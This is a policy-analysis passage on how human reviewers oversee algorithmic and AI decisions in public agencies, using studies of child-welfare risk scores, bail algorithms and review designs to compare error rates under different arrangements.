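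Equal following shows that people don't distinguish between two kinds of advice. It doesn't show how much of either they accept. The difference matters for error rates, as a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones illustrates. If she accepts both at the same rate *r*, her catch rate and her false override rate are both 1 − *r*, and the condition for review to reduce errors, *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, becomes

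*e* > 1/2

A reviewer who accepts outputs regardless of their quality reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 cases, a reviewer who accepts 95% of outputs in this way raises the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 950. One who accepts 55% raises it to 4,550. The first reviewer adds fewer errors, although she catches only 5% of the system's mistakes and the second catches 45%.

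The professionals in the experiment were in a poor position to do better than this because Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave them the same details about each applicant as the software. In follow-up interviews, participants said that they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software could, but the experiment did not include such situations. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on the results.

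Although the professionals followed the recommendations only weakly, the recommendations still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the generic version, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. With the fair version, the gender gap disappeared. A reviewer can reject nearly half of a biased system's recommendations and still pass on some of its bias if the rejections are unrelated to that bias.

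The experiment also shows that selective adherence is hard to measure. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic version more often when it agreed with their own preferences, but their estimates show that those preferences influenced choices just as much without any software. Someone who prefers German applicants will agree more often with software that recommends Germans, even if she never looks at the recommendation. An agency can find out whether the advice is strengthening a prejudice only if it knows what its reviewers would have decided without the advice.

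### A fault that produced wrong scores

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reported families an investigator should visit. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. If the score for a child's predicted risk of going into foster care is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

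A database fault then turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the fault gave the researchers a rare chance to study real decisions made with them.

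Workers were good at recognising scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When a family's correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Later outcomes supported these decisions. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the rest.

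They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the families who had a mandatory flag by mistake, which looks like a catch rate in the middle of the planning range. But they declined 34% of all families with a mandatory flag, so much of that 43% may reflect a general willingness to decline flagged cases. Some families with a mistaken flag probably needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had reported.

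Workers used the score without relying on it completely. A worker who never looked at the score would also have resisted the wrong ones, but De-Arteaga and colleagues show that not everyone ignored it. After the launch, the investigation rate for families whose correct score called for a flag rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed around 45%.

The call workers were well placed to resist a wrong score. They had heard the call, could open county records that still contained the correct information, and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who start after the tool arrives would do as well. The error in the housing claim would also be harder to catch, because it is in the income register itself and only the payslips and the employer's letter contradict it.

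Interviews also suggest that officials seldom defer completely. Thea Snow asked frontline staff how they used such tools, and most described combining the output with their own judgment. Some ignored it, and few simply accepted it. The interviews are useful evidence of what staff intend to do, but people can't report deference they haven't noticed.

### Whether workers reduced the tool's racial disparities

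Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used Allegheny County's data to study how workers affected the tool's racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data from the county.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
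| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparities by 10.8 points. This fairly describes the last two rows, but the first row shows that the gap in actual decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced. Workers seem to have prevented a new disparity more than they removed an existing one.

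The simulated rule would also have led to more investigations, covering about 59% of these children compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions. Some of the difference between the gaps may come from the number of investigations rather than from how the tool ranked the families.

In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also note that accuracy here means predicting the outcome the tool was built to predict, which isn't the only thing workers care about. An agency that finds its reviewers two points more or less accurate than its software should first check how the data were prepared.

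### When staff know what the tool leaves out

The best evidence that officials can benefit from a score without following it is a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

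The tool summarised a family's past records in a score but had no access to the current allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Their training had included examples in which the score and the allegation conflicted, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history, so everyone knew the score did not reflect the current allegation.

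Teams wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available. They didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Even so, children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The index result is barely significant at the 5% level and the injury result is just short of it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

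Grimon and Mills attribute the gain to better choices about whom to visit. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm when the team had the tool, which suggests that teams got better at recognising safe families. Siblings, custody and changes over time also came up more often in meeting notes. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This may be because the score saved the team from piecing together a long family history, which left more attention for the new allegation.

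The trial didn't measure how often teams caught a wrong score. But when teams saw that a child had the highest score and decided against a visit, they were apparently right more often than teams that made the same choice without seeing the score. Among children with the highest score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it.

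It is less clear whether the teams did better than the tool would have done alone. The law did not allow a trial group in which the tool decided, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Teams with the tool still did better, but the difference could be due to chance. The case for keeping people is stronger on fairness, because the simulated rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated on their own. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but this estimate is rough because the trial included only 170 Black children.

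A caseworker who signs drafts alone has no team to discuss them with, but an agency could still copy the division of information. A reviewer who reads the claimant's own account first, and knows the software hasn't read it, has a definite reason to disagree in some cases.

### Judges who override bail algorithms

American judges often decide on bail by predicting whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that risk scores would make such decisions more consistent and reserve jail for people at high risk. Kentucky made the scores mandatory in 2011. Stevenson found that judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years.

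A recommendation can change decisions even if the score behind it stays the same. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, emphasises that the predictions had not changed. Albright attributes the effect to recommendations protecting judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Officials may therefore follow advice they doubt because it is safer for them, and training them to spot errors won't remove that motive.

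Judges can also have goals that the algorithm isn't designed to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing recommendations in systematic ways that suggest such goals. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested a bail algorithm in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on about 1,900 hearings. The algorithm recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge saw its output in about half of the hearings, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge didn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge did. Most of the agreement therefore didn't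 come from the judge following advice, and an agreement rate of 75% would be a very misleading measure of the algorithm's influence.

The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

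Neither team could observe whether a defendant would have committed a crime if the judge had decided differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to compare decisions with and without the advice, and calculated a range of possible results for the algorithm alone. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain, so the team could estimate how those people behave.

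The skilled judges used the file much as the others did and overrode the algorithm about as often. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent offence by someone else on release. Skilled judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but their backgrounds and experience were otherwise similar, so an agency would have struggled to identify them from their CVs.

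Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at using algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards.

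In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in court decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This conclusion fits the Dane County trial well, and it also fits the city if most judges there had their own views about whom to release.

### How the benchmark changes the answer

The two bail studies conflict partly because the algorithm had a different task in each. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge, so the algorithm and the judge could differ only in which defendants they released.

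In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released. The same algorithm loses to the judge in one comparison and wins in the other:

| Who decides | Defendants with cash bail | Would have offended | Unnecessary bail | Missed offenders | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 75 | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 360 | 100 | 260 | 50 | 310 |
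| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 250 | 85 | 165 | 65 | 230 |

The algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge but is stricter. The second row is relevant to an agency that would install the algorithm with its existing threshold, and the third to one that can change the threshold. The Dane County result may also reflect the particular judge, since Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one. That judge could have been as good as the best 10% in the city.

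A similar choice affects the research on people and AI in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis in which AI agents find and read the studies, estimates the shortfall at 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the higher figure doesn't prove that combinations are getting worse.

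Requiring officials with software to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. Suppose officials are right in 70% of cases, software in 90%, and officials with software in 85%. The combination fails this standard, though claimants are much better off than without the software. An agency should compare 85% with 70% when deciding whether to buy the software, and with 90% when deciding whether review by officials improves accuracy.

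Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI improved performance when people alone were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. The Colorado teams may have been better than their tool, since they knew the allegation and the tool didn't have it. As software improves, it will outperform more of its reviewers unless they have information that it lacks.

### Choosing a figure for each kind of output

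The table sets out the differences between the studies that seem to matter most for the results.

| Reviewers | What they knew that the system did not | What they could see at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch civil servants | A colleague's assessment | The conflict, in one table | Very few followed the score |
| Hiring and banking professionals | Nothing | Only the details the software also used | Little better than chance at following advice, and no gain from it |
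| Allegheny hotline staff | The call and the correct records | The conflict, if they looked | Often resisted wrong scores, mainly those that were too low |
| Colorado teams | The current allegation | The allegation, before the score | Better decisions than without the tool |
| City bail judges | Defendants' circumstances | No sign of who would offend | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it |

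For the city's housing software, this suggests using different catch rates for different outputs. If the draft gives one wage and the screen shows a payslip with another, 60% may be too low, although the Dutch figure of 89% comes from people who made a single decision with no workload. If the employer's letter is somewhere in a long file, the middle of the range is more reasonable. If the caseworker sees only an urgency score and the register it came from, he has no independent evidence, and even 20% may be too high.

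Predictions need separate treatment because nobody can check them when they are made. A caseworker can't look up whether a family will lose its home next year, so a catch rate for a single case means little. The agency has to wait for outcomes and compare whole groups, as the Colorado trial did.

The field studies also suggest that agencies should worry more about false overrides. In the worked example, review stops reducing errors once the false override rate passes 3.2%. The Dane County judge departed from the algorithm in about a quarter of cases after seeing its advice, and hotline staff declined a third of the mandatory flags. Many of those departures were justified, since both tools left out things the officials had to consider. But when departures are this common, even a small share of mistaken ones can add as many errors as reviewers correct.

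## Designing the reviewer's part in the decision

Some US officials doubt that agencies can keep having a person check everything AI does. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called this "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. He would let AI agents do the work and report back to people, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, had argued much the same in the spring. One of the units he works for handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and expects that many fraudulent carriers escape. Unless people leave the loop, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor", as FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports. Other officials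 disagree. At the same event as Rojas, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

Rojas and Saini meant narrower changes than these quotations suggest. Rojas was discussing agents with minimal privileges on closely monitored networks, and Saini was discussing low-risk steps such as asking a carrier for documents. Neither proposed automating benefit refusals. But even a request for documents can do harm, as the invented agent's incomplete request did in the housing claim.

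Cost is a good reason to choose carefully which cases officials see, but it doesn't make refusals safe to automate. A wrong refusal harms the claimant just as much when the agency is short of staff. Context's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* describes a Michigan case in which 40,000 people faced false accusations of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. In Arkansas, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost three of her eight hours of daily help in 2016. She was told only that a nurse's computer had made the decision.

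### Four ways to use officials

The table compares four arrangements for 10,000 yes-or-no cases in which the software is wrong 5% of the time. All inputs are illustrative, and an agency would need to replace them with its own. A reviewer who sees the software's output catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. An official who decides a case alone is wrong 8% of the time.

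| Arrangement | Judgements by officials | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 |
| An official reviews every output | 10,000 | 390 |
| The system defers its 2,000 least certain cases to officials | 2,000 | 360 |
| An official and the system judge separately, and a third party settles disagreements | 11,220 | 162 |
| The system grants alone, and an official reviews every proposed refusal | 3,000 | 374 |

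In the opening example, full review leaves 390 errors. The EDPS recommends adding a second reviewer for critical decisions, which it calls the "four-eyes principle". If the second reviewer checks all the first one's decisions with the same catch rate and false override rate, the work doubles and errors fall to 348. The second reviewer corrects 234 of the 390 remaining mistakes but spoils about 192 of the 9,610 decisions that were right.

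Deferral means having a person decide the cases where a system's prediction is least certain. Many systems produce a probability, such as a 93% chance that a claimant qualifies, and the least certain cases are those closest to 50%. Suppose a system would make 500 errors in 10,000 cases, 300 of them in the 2,000 least certain cases. Officials decide those 2,000 without a suggestion from the software and get 160 wrong. The system decides the other 8,000 and gets 200 wrong, so the total falls from 500 errors to 360. No person reviews those 8,000 decisions before they take effect, so the legal safeguards for automated decisions apply to them.

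If the agency defers a share *q* of cases, these hold a share *u* of the system's errors, and officials err at a rate *h* on them, then

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *u*) + *qh*

Deferral reduces errors only if *h* is below *eu*/*q*, the system's error rate in the cases it defers, which is 15% in the example. Officials may well find those cases hard too. If they erred in 9.5% of them, deferral would leave 390 errors, the same as full review, but would still require only a fifth as many judgements.

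The bigger risk is that the system reports high confidence when it is wrong. If its reported uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the 2,000 deferred cases would contain only 20% of those errors, and deferral would leave 560 wrong decisions, more than the software makes alone. The warehouse worker's claim shows how a confident error can happen. The income register gives a clear figure for her wage, so nothing in that figure would lead the software to report doubt. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases automatically, and suggests that benefits software should alert an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. That rule would have caught her case because it compares two sources instead of relying on the software's confidence.

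### Separate judgements

A second reviewer adds more if she reaches her own view before she sees anyone else's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a version of this in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person decides.

With a system that errs in 5% of cases and an official who errs in 8%, both are wrong in 40 of 10,000 cases, and nobody notices because they agree. They disagree in 1,220 cases. In 460 of these the system is wrong, and in 760 the official is. If the person who settles the disagreements errs in 10% of them, that adds 122 errors, for a total of 162. With *t* as that person's error rate, the formula is

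remaining error rate = *eh* + [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*h*]*t*

The result is this good only if the official's errors are independent of the system's. In casework they often won't be, because both may use the same out-of-date register. Suppose the official still errs in 8% of all cases, but in 40% of the cases the system gets wrong. The two then agree on 200 wrong answers, and total errors rise to 290. If the person who settles disagreements also errs in 40% of the cases the system gets wrong, the total is 380, and nearly all the advantage over ordinary review is gone.

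Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing sets of human and machine judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In all six, it was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the method in all six. The method can beat the machine only if people and the machine are about equally accurate and mostly make different mistakes, and in these data they tended to make the same ones. The team also combined judgements that people had already made, so nobody in the data had worked under this arrangement.

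The method saves labour compared with having three people vote, which few benefits agencies do, but it takes more work than using one reviewer. It needs 11,220 judgements in the example, and the first official has to work through each file without a draft or a summary. An agency might reserve it for a small number of serious decisions, such as accusing someone of fraud.

The software's threshold can also make one kind of error more likely. If the software recommends approval unless refusal is almost certainly correct, one official is usually enough to approve a case, while a refusal usually takes two.

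### Granting without refusing

A simpler way to protect claimants is to let the system approve applications but never refuse one. How many errors remain depends on how the system's errors divide between wrong grants and wrong refusals. Suppose it proposes 7,000 grants, of which 200 are wrong, and 3,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong. The grants take effect at once, and a reviewer with the usual rates checks only the refusals.

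| | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official reviews every output | 134 | 256 | 390 |
| An official reviews only the proposed refusals | 254 | 120 | 374 |

The number of wrong refusals falls by more than half even though the reviewer is no better at spotting them. Under full review, he wrongly turns 136 correct grants into refusals, and he can't do that to grants he never sees. But leaving grants unreviewed also results in 120 more wrong grants. These can harm claimants too, since an agency may later ask for money back from someone who has spent it.

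Canada's immigration department uses a version of this rule. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists tools that automatically approve the eligibility of routine applications, mostly before an officer checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. For electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine, the system also gives final approval in some cases. No tool on the list refuses anyone. In a notice about visitor visas, the department (IRCC, 2022) said that the system doesn't recommend refusals either, so the officer has no suggested refusal to follow.

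An officer can still infer something when a file isn't approved automatically. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse once a file carries a high-risk flag. She also points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. If so, they have very little time to resist a first impression. Another lawyer says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them. The department replies that its tools are mainly rule-based and do not make or alter decisions. None of this shows how many refusals are wrong.

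Reviewers may assume that any file sent to them has a problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions partly addresses this in its checks on Universal Credit advances by hiding the score from reviewers and mixing in a control group. An agency that grants applications automatically could likewise send its officers some files that the system would have approved, so that they know a file in their queue may be ordinary.

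The rule is also harder to apply when the decision is an amount, because a package that is too small is partly a refusal. *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*, an Australian MP's policy paper, mentions reports that the government calculates disability support and aged care packages with no person able to override the result. To keep the protection, the system could award the full amount requested, and a person would decide on anything less.

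A fixed budget creates a similar difficulty. Nowak (2026) adopts the rule in *AllotNet*, a model for allocating humanitarian aid that has so far been trained only on synthetic data. The model may build a queue for people to review but may not reject anyone. But if the money runs out halfway down the queue, a household near the bottom gets nothing, even though the model didn't reject it. The reviewer would therefore have to check the bottom of the queue as well as the top.

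*Automated decision-making*, an analysis by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, recommends fully automating simple cases in which someone is eligible, and involving a person wherever the law gives officials discretion. That seems the right starting point for the city, which could pay clear claims automatically, refer claims to an official when the form and the register don't match, and have an official decide every refusal.

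### Who waits in the slower queue

Deferral gives some people a quick decision and makes others wait for an official, and some groups may have to wait more often than others. Models' predictions tend to be less certain for groups with few examples in the training data. Suppose 8,000 applicants belong to a majority group and 2,000 to a minority, and the system defers 15% of the first group and 40% of the second. The minority then makes up a fifth of the applicants but two-fifths of those waiting for an official.

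In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use hypothetical examples from lending and criminal justice to consider whether this could break British discrimination law. They think direct discrimination is unlikely, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is a more serious possibility. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The agency would have to show that deferral reduces errors and that a less discriminatory method would not be enough.

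They prefer to show the official every output and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the official keeps whatever information the output contains. They say that this is a legal preference and that it may not lead to better decisions. Flagging loses an advantage of deferral, which is that the official decides without a suggestion to follow. A flag could also prompt an official to refuse someone the system would have approved.

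Sargeant and colleagues support their doubts about overrides by citing Angelova and colleagues, who they say found that most lenders' overrides are no better than random. The cited work appears to be the study of bail judges, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than they suggest.

A longer wait can also bring a better decision. In the worked example, officials get 8% of the deferred cases wrong, while the software would have got 15% of them wrong. People whose cases are deferred are worse off if their rent falls due before an official reviews their file, but better off if the city pays them provisionally while they wait.

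A model may also be overconfident about a group, which is easier to overlook. For example, it might give people in the group a 90% chance of being ineligible when only 70% are. Too few of their cases are then deferred to officials, and more of them quickly receive wrong decisions. An agency therefore needs to compare the deferral rate and the error rate among non-deferred cases across groups. If the model is overconfident about one group, the agency can correct the probabilities, which Sargeant and colleagues also count among the less discriminatory alternatives.

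### What the European checklist rests on

Whichever arrangement an agency chooses, it has to decide what the official sees and under what conditions he works. The EDPS report of September 2025 is a good checklist for these decisions. It says that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight, but the evidence for its own recommendations is uneven.

| Recommendation | Evidence that it helps people catch errors |
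|---|---|
| Have the reviewer judge before seeing the output | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Explain the output | Many experiments, some of which found harm |
| Make the interface clear and encourage critical thinking | Experiments on prompts and delays, mostly with the public |
| Allow enough time | Some experimental support, none from casework |
| Train reviewers on the system's failures | Some experimental support from process control |
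| Let reviewers override without fear | Real cases of failure, but no trial of a remedy |
| Provide stable and humane working conditions | Mostly interviews and field observation |

The EDPS also recommends audits and test items, which let an agency find out whether the rest of the design is working.

### Judging before the draft appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

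Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

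| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing steps | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |

The forcing steps more than tripled the catch rate, but participants still did far worse than people who had never seen the AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. A 30-second wait also adds much less to an official's workload than deciding every case twice.

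Overall accuracy was almost the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%), so if the steps helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt a little when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, though the difference may be due to chance. If the drop is real, the same steps would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65% with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. An agency with fairly accurate software should therefore test a forcing step on correct outputs too, and perhaps use it only for proposed refusals.

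One of the designs without a forcing step, similar to the yellow flag that Sargeant and colleagues favour, showed participants how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. These participants did not perform significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

Participants who liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so asking staff which screen they prefer is a poor way to choose one. Forcing steps also don't help everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought did clearly better with them on the full task, which also required a suitable replacement. The steps made no significant difference for the others.

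*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gives stronger support for deciding first, although its experiment didn't test whether people catch bad advice, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct. In the experiment, 130 people were given two well-known multiple-choice brain teasers. Those who could try each puzzle before consulting ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who had it from the start and 33% for those without it. The first group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the second, an average of 1.33 compared with 0.63, perhaps because having their own answer made them want to check it. If so, deciding first would help with officials who ignore good advice, but it could do harm when the advice is bad.

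Making a judgement first doesn't completely protect people from being influenced by the AI's suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, but in their final answers they still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.57 for their own. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 for the AI's estimate and 0.50 for their own.

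The alternative, showing a finished answer every time, may become riskier the longer people use it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people who got direct answers came to rely on the system more over time than people whose tool supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the direct-answer group was less able to notice even obvious errors.

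Instead of making the caseworker decide the whole claim first, the city could have him enter the claimant's current monthly income and where he found it before he sees the draft. He would have to open the payslips and probably the employer's letter, and the software could flag that his figure differs from the register's. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't commit him to an outcome. The design is promising, but nobody has tested it on caseworkers.

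### Explanations and links to the file

The EDPS says that system decisions should be explainable, but it also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption. Both positions are reasonable, because a claimant needs an explanation to challenge a decision, whether or not that explanation helps the reviewer.

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing to reviewers. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants estimated sale prices, first alone and then with an AI. Some also saw a standard explanation showing how much each feature had contributed to the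 AI's estimate. These participants tended to move closer to the AI's figure than those who saw no explanation. Another kind of explanation in the same study did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend on what the explanation contains.

Spatola cites an analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. By that standard, "income was the most important factor" is useless to the caseworker, who would still have to go through the whole file to check the income. "Monthly income of 2,100, from the register, last updated in February" shows him what to check, and the date alone might make him suspicious.

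A link to the source text makes checking easier still. The US Social Security Administration has a tool that answers employees' policy questions and links each answer to the underlying document. The agency's AI chief said in June 2026 that frontline staff use it daily and that use had "exploded", according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. This shows that staff find the tool convenient, but not that they follow the links or catch more wrong answers when they do.

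Links don't show the caseworker what the summary left out. If he clicks on the old wage in the summary, the link opens the register, which shows the same wage, and he still hasn't opened the employer's letter. To reveal omissions, the screen would also have to list the documents in the file that the summary doesn't use. That list would be long for a file with forty unused documents, but it might contain only two or three in the warehouse worker's case.

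### Time, training and permission to disagree

A caseworker who signs two hundred drafts in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. None of the designs above can work at that speed. The EDPS asks for "appropriate and sufficient time" and rightly adds that this depends on the task, since judging whether a picture shows an offence takes longer than judging whether it shows a car. The pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, which supports the recommendation, but no experiment shows how many minutes a caseworker needs.

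The choice of arrangement largely determines how much time officials have for each case. With 1,000 hours of officials' time, the agency can spend 6 minutes on each of 10,000 cases or 30 minutes on each of 2,000. The comparison between full review and deferral assumed the same official working at the same pace, so it probably understates the benefit of deferral, because an official with half an hour could telephone the claimant.

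The EDPS recommends training reviewers with examples of the system's failures and teaching them how to respond. It cites process-control research finding that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. General instruction about AI seems less useful, since the physicians had 20 hours of it and wrong advice still misled them. The Colorado social workers did better after practising on conflicting examples, although the trial didn't separate the effect of that training from everything else. A morning on ten real drafts with out-of-date wages or missing letters would probably help the city's reviewers more than a course on how language models work.

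Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. The EDPS points out that an official might not override a system for fear of what happens if the system turns out to be right. Managers can create that fear without forbidding overrides. At the July hearing on veterans' claims, a member of Congress said that the VA routinely punishes employees who miss production standards, according to FedScoop. Opening a file takes time that an examiner in that position needs to meet the standard, and finding an error brings no reward. The EDPS also reports that participants in the European experiment with hiring and banking professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

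An agency can at least make agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort. The Dutch city could ask caseworkers for one sentence in every case, naming the document that decided it, instead of asking for a justification only when they depart from Avola's advice. Removing all effort from overrides would be a mistake, because overriding correct advice can cancel out the benefit of review. No trial has compared these rules, so the case for equal effort rests on the finding that people correct fewer errors when correction takes extra work.

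If the register is out of date for one claimant, it is probably out of date for many others, and overriding one draft leaves the other errors in place. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and be accountable when things go wrong. The caseworker needs to know who that person is and be able to report a suspected pattern of errors without first proving it.

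### Making the work bearable

Reviewing drafts all day is dull, and the boredom may cause errors. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and each gave feedback on at least five a week. They complained most about repetition, not knowing whether their feedback made any difference, and having little contact with students or one another.

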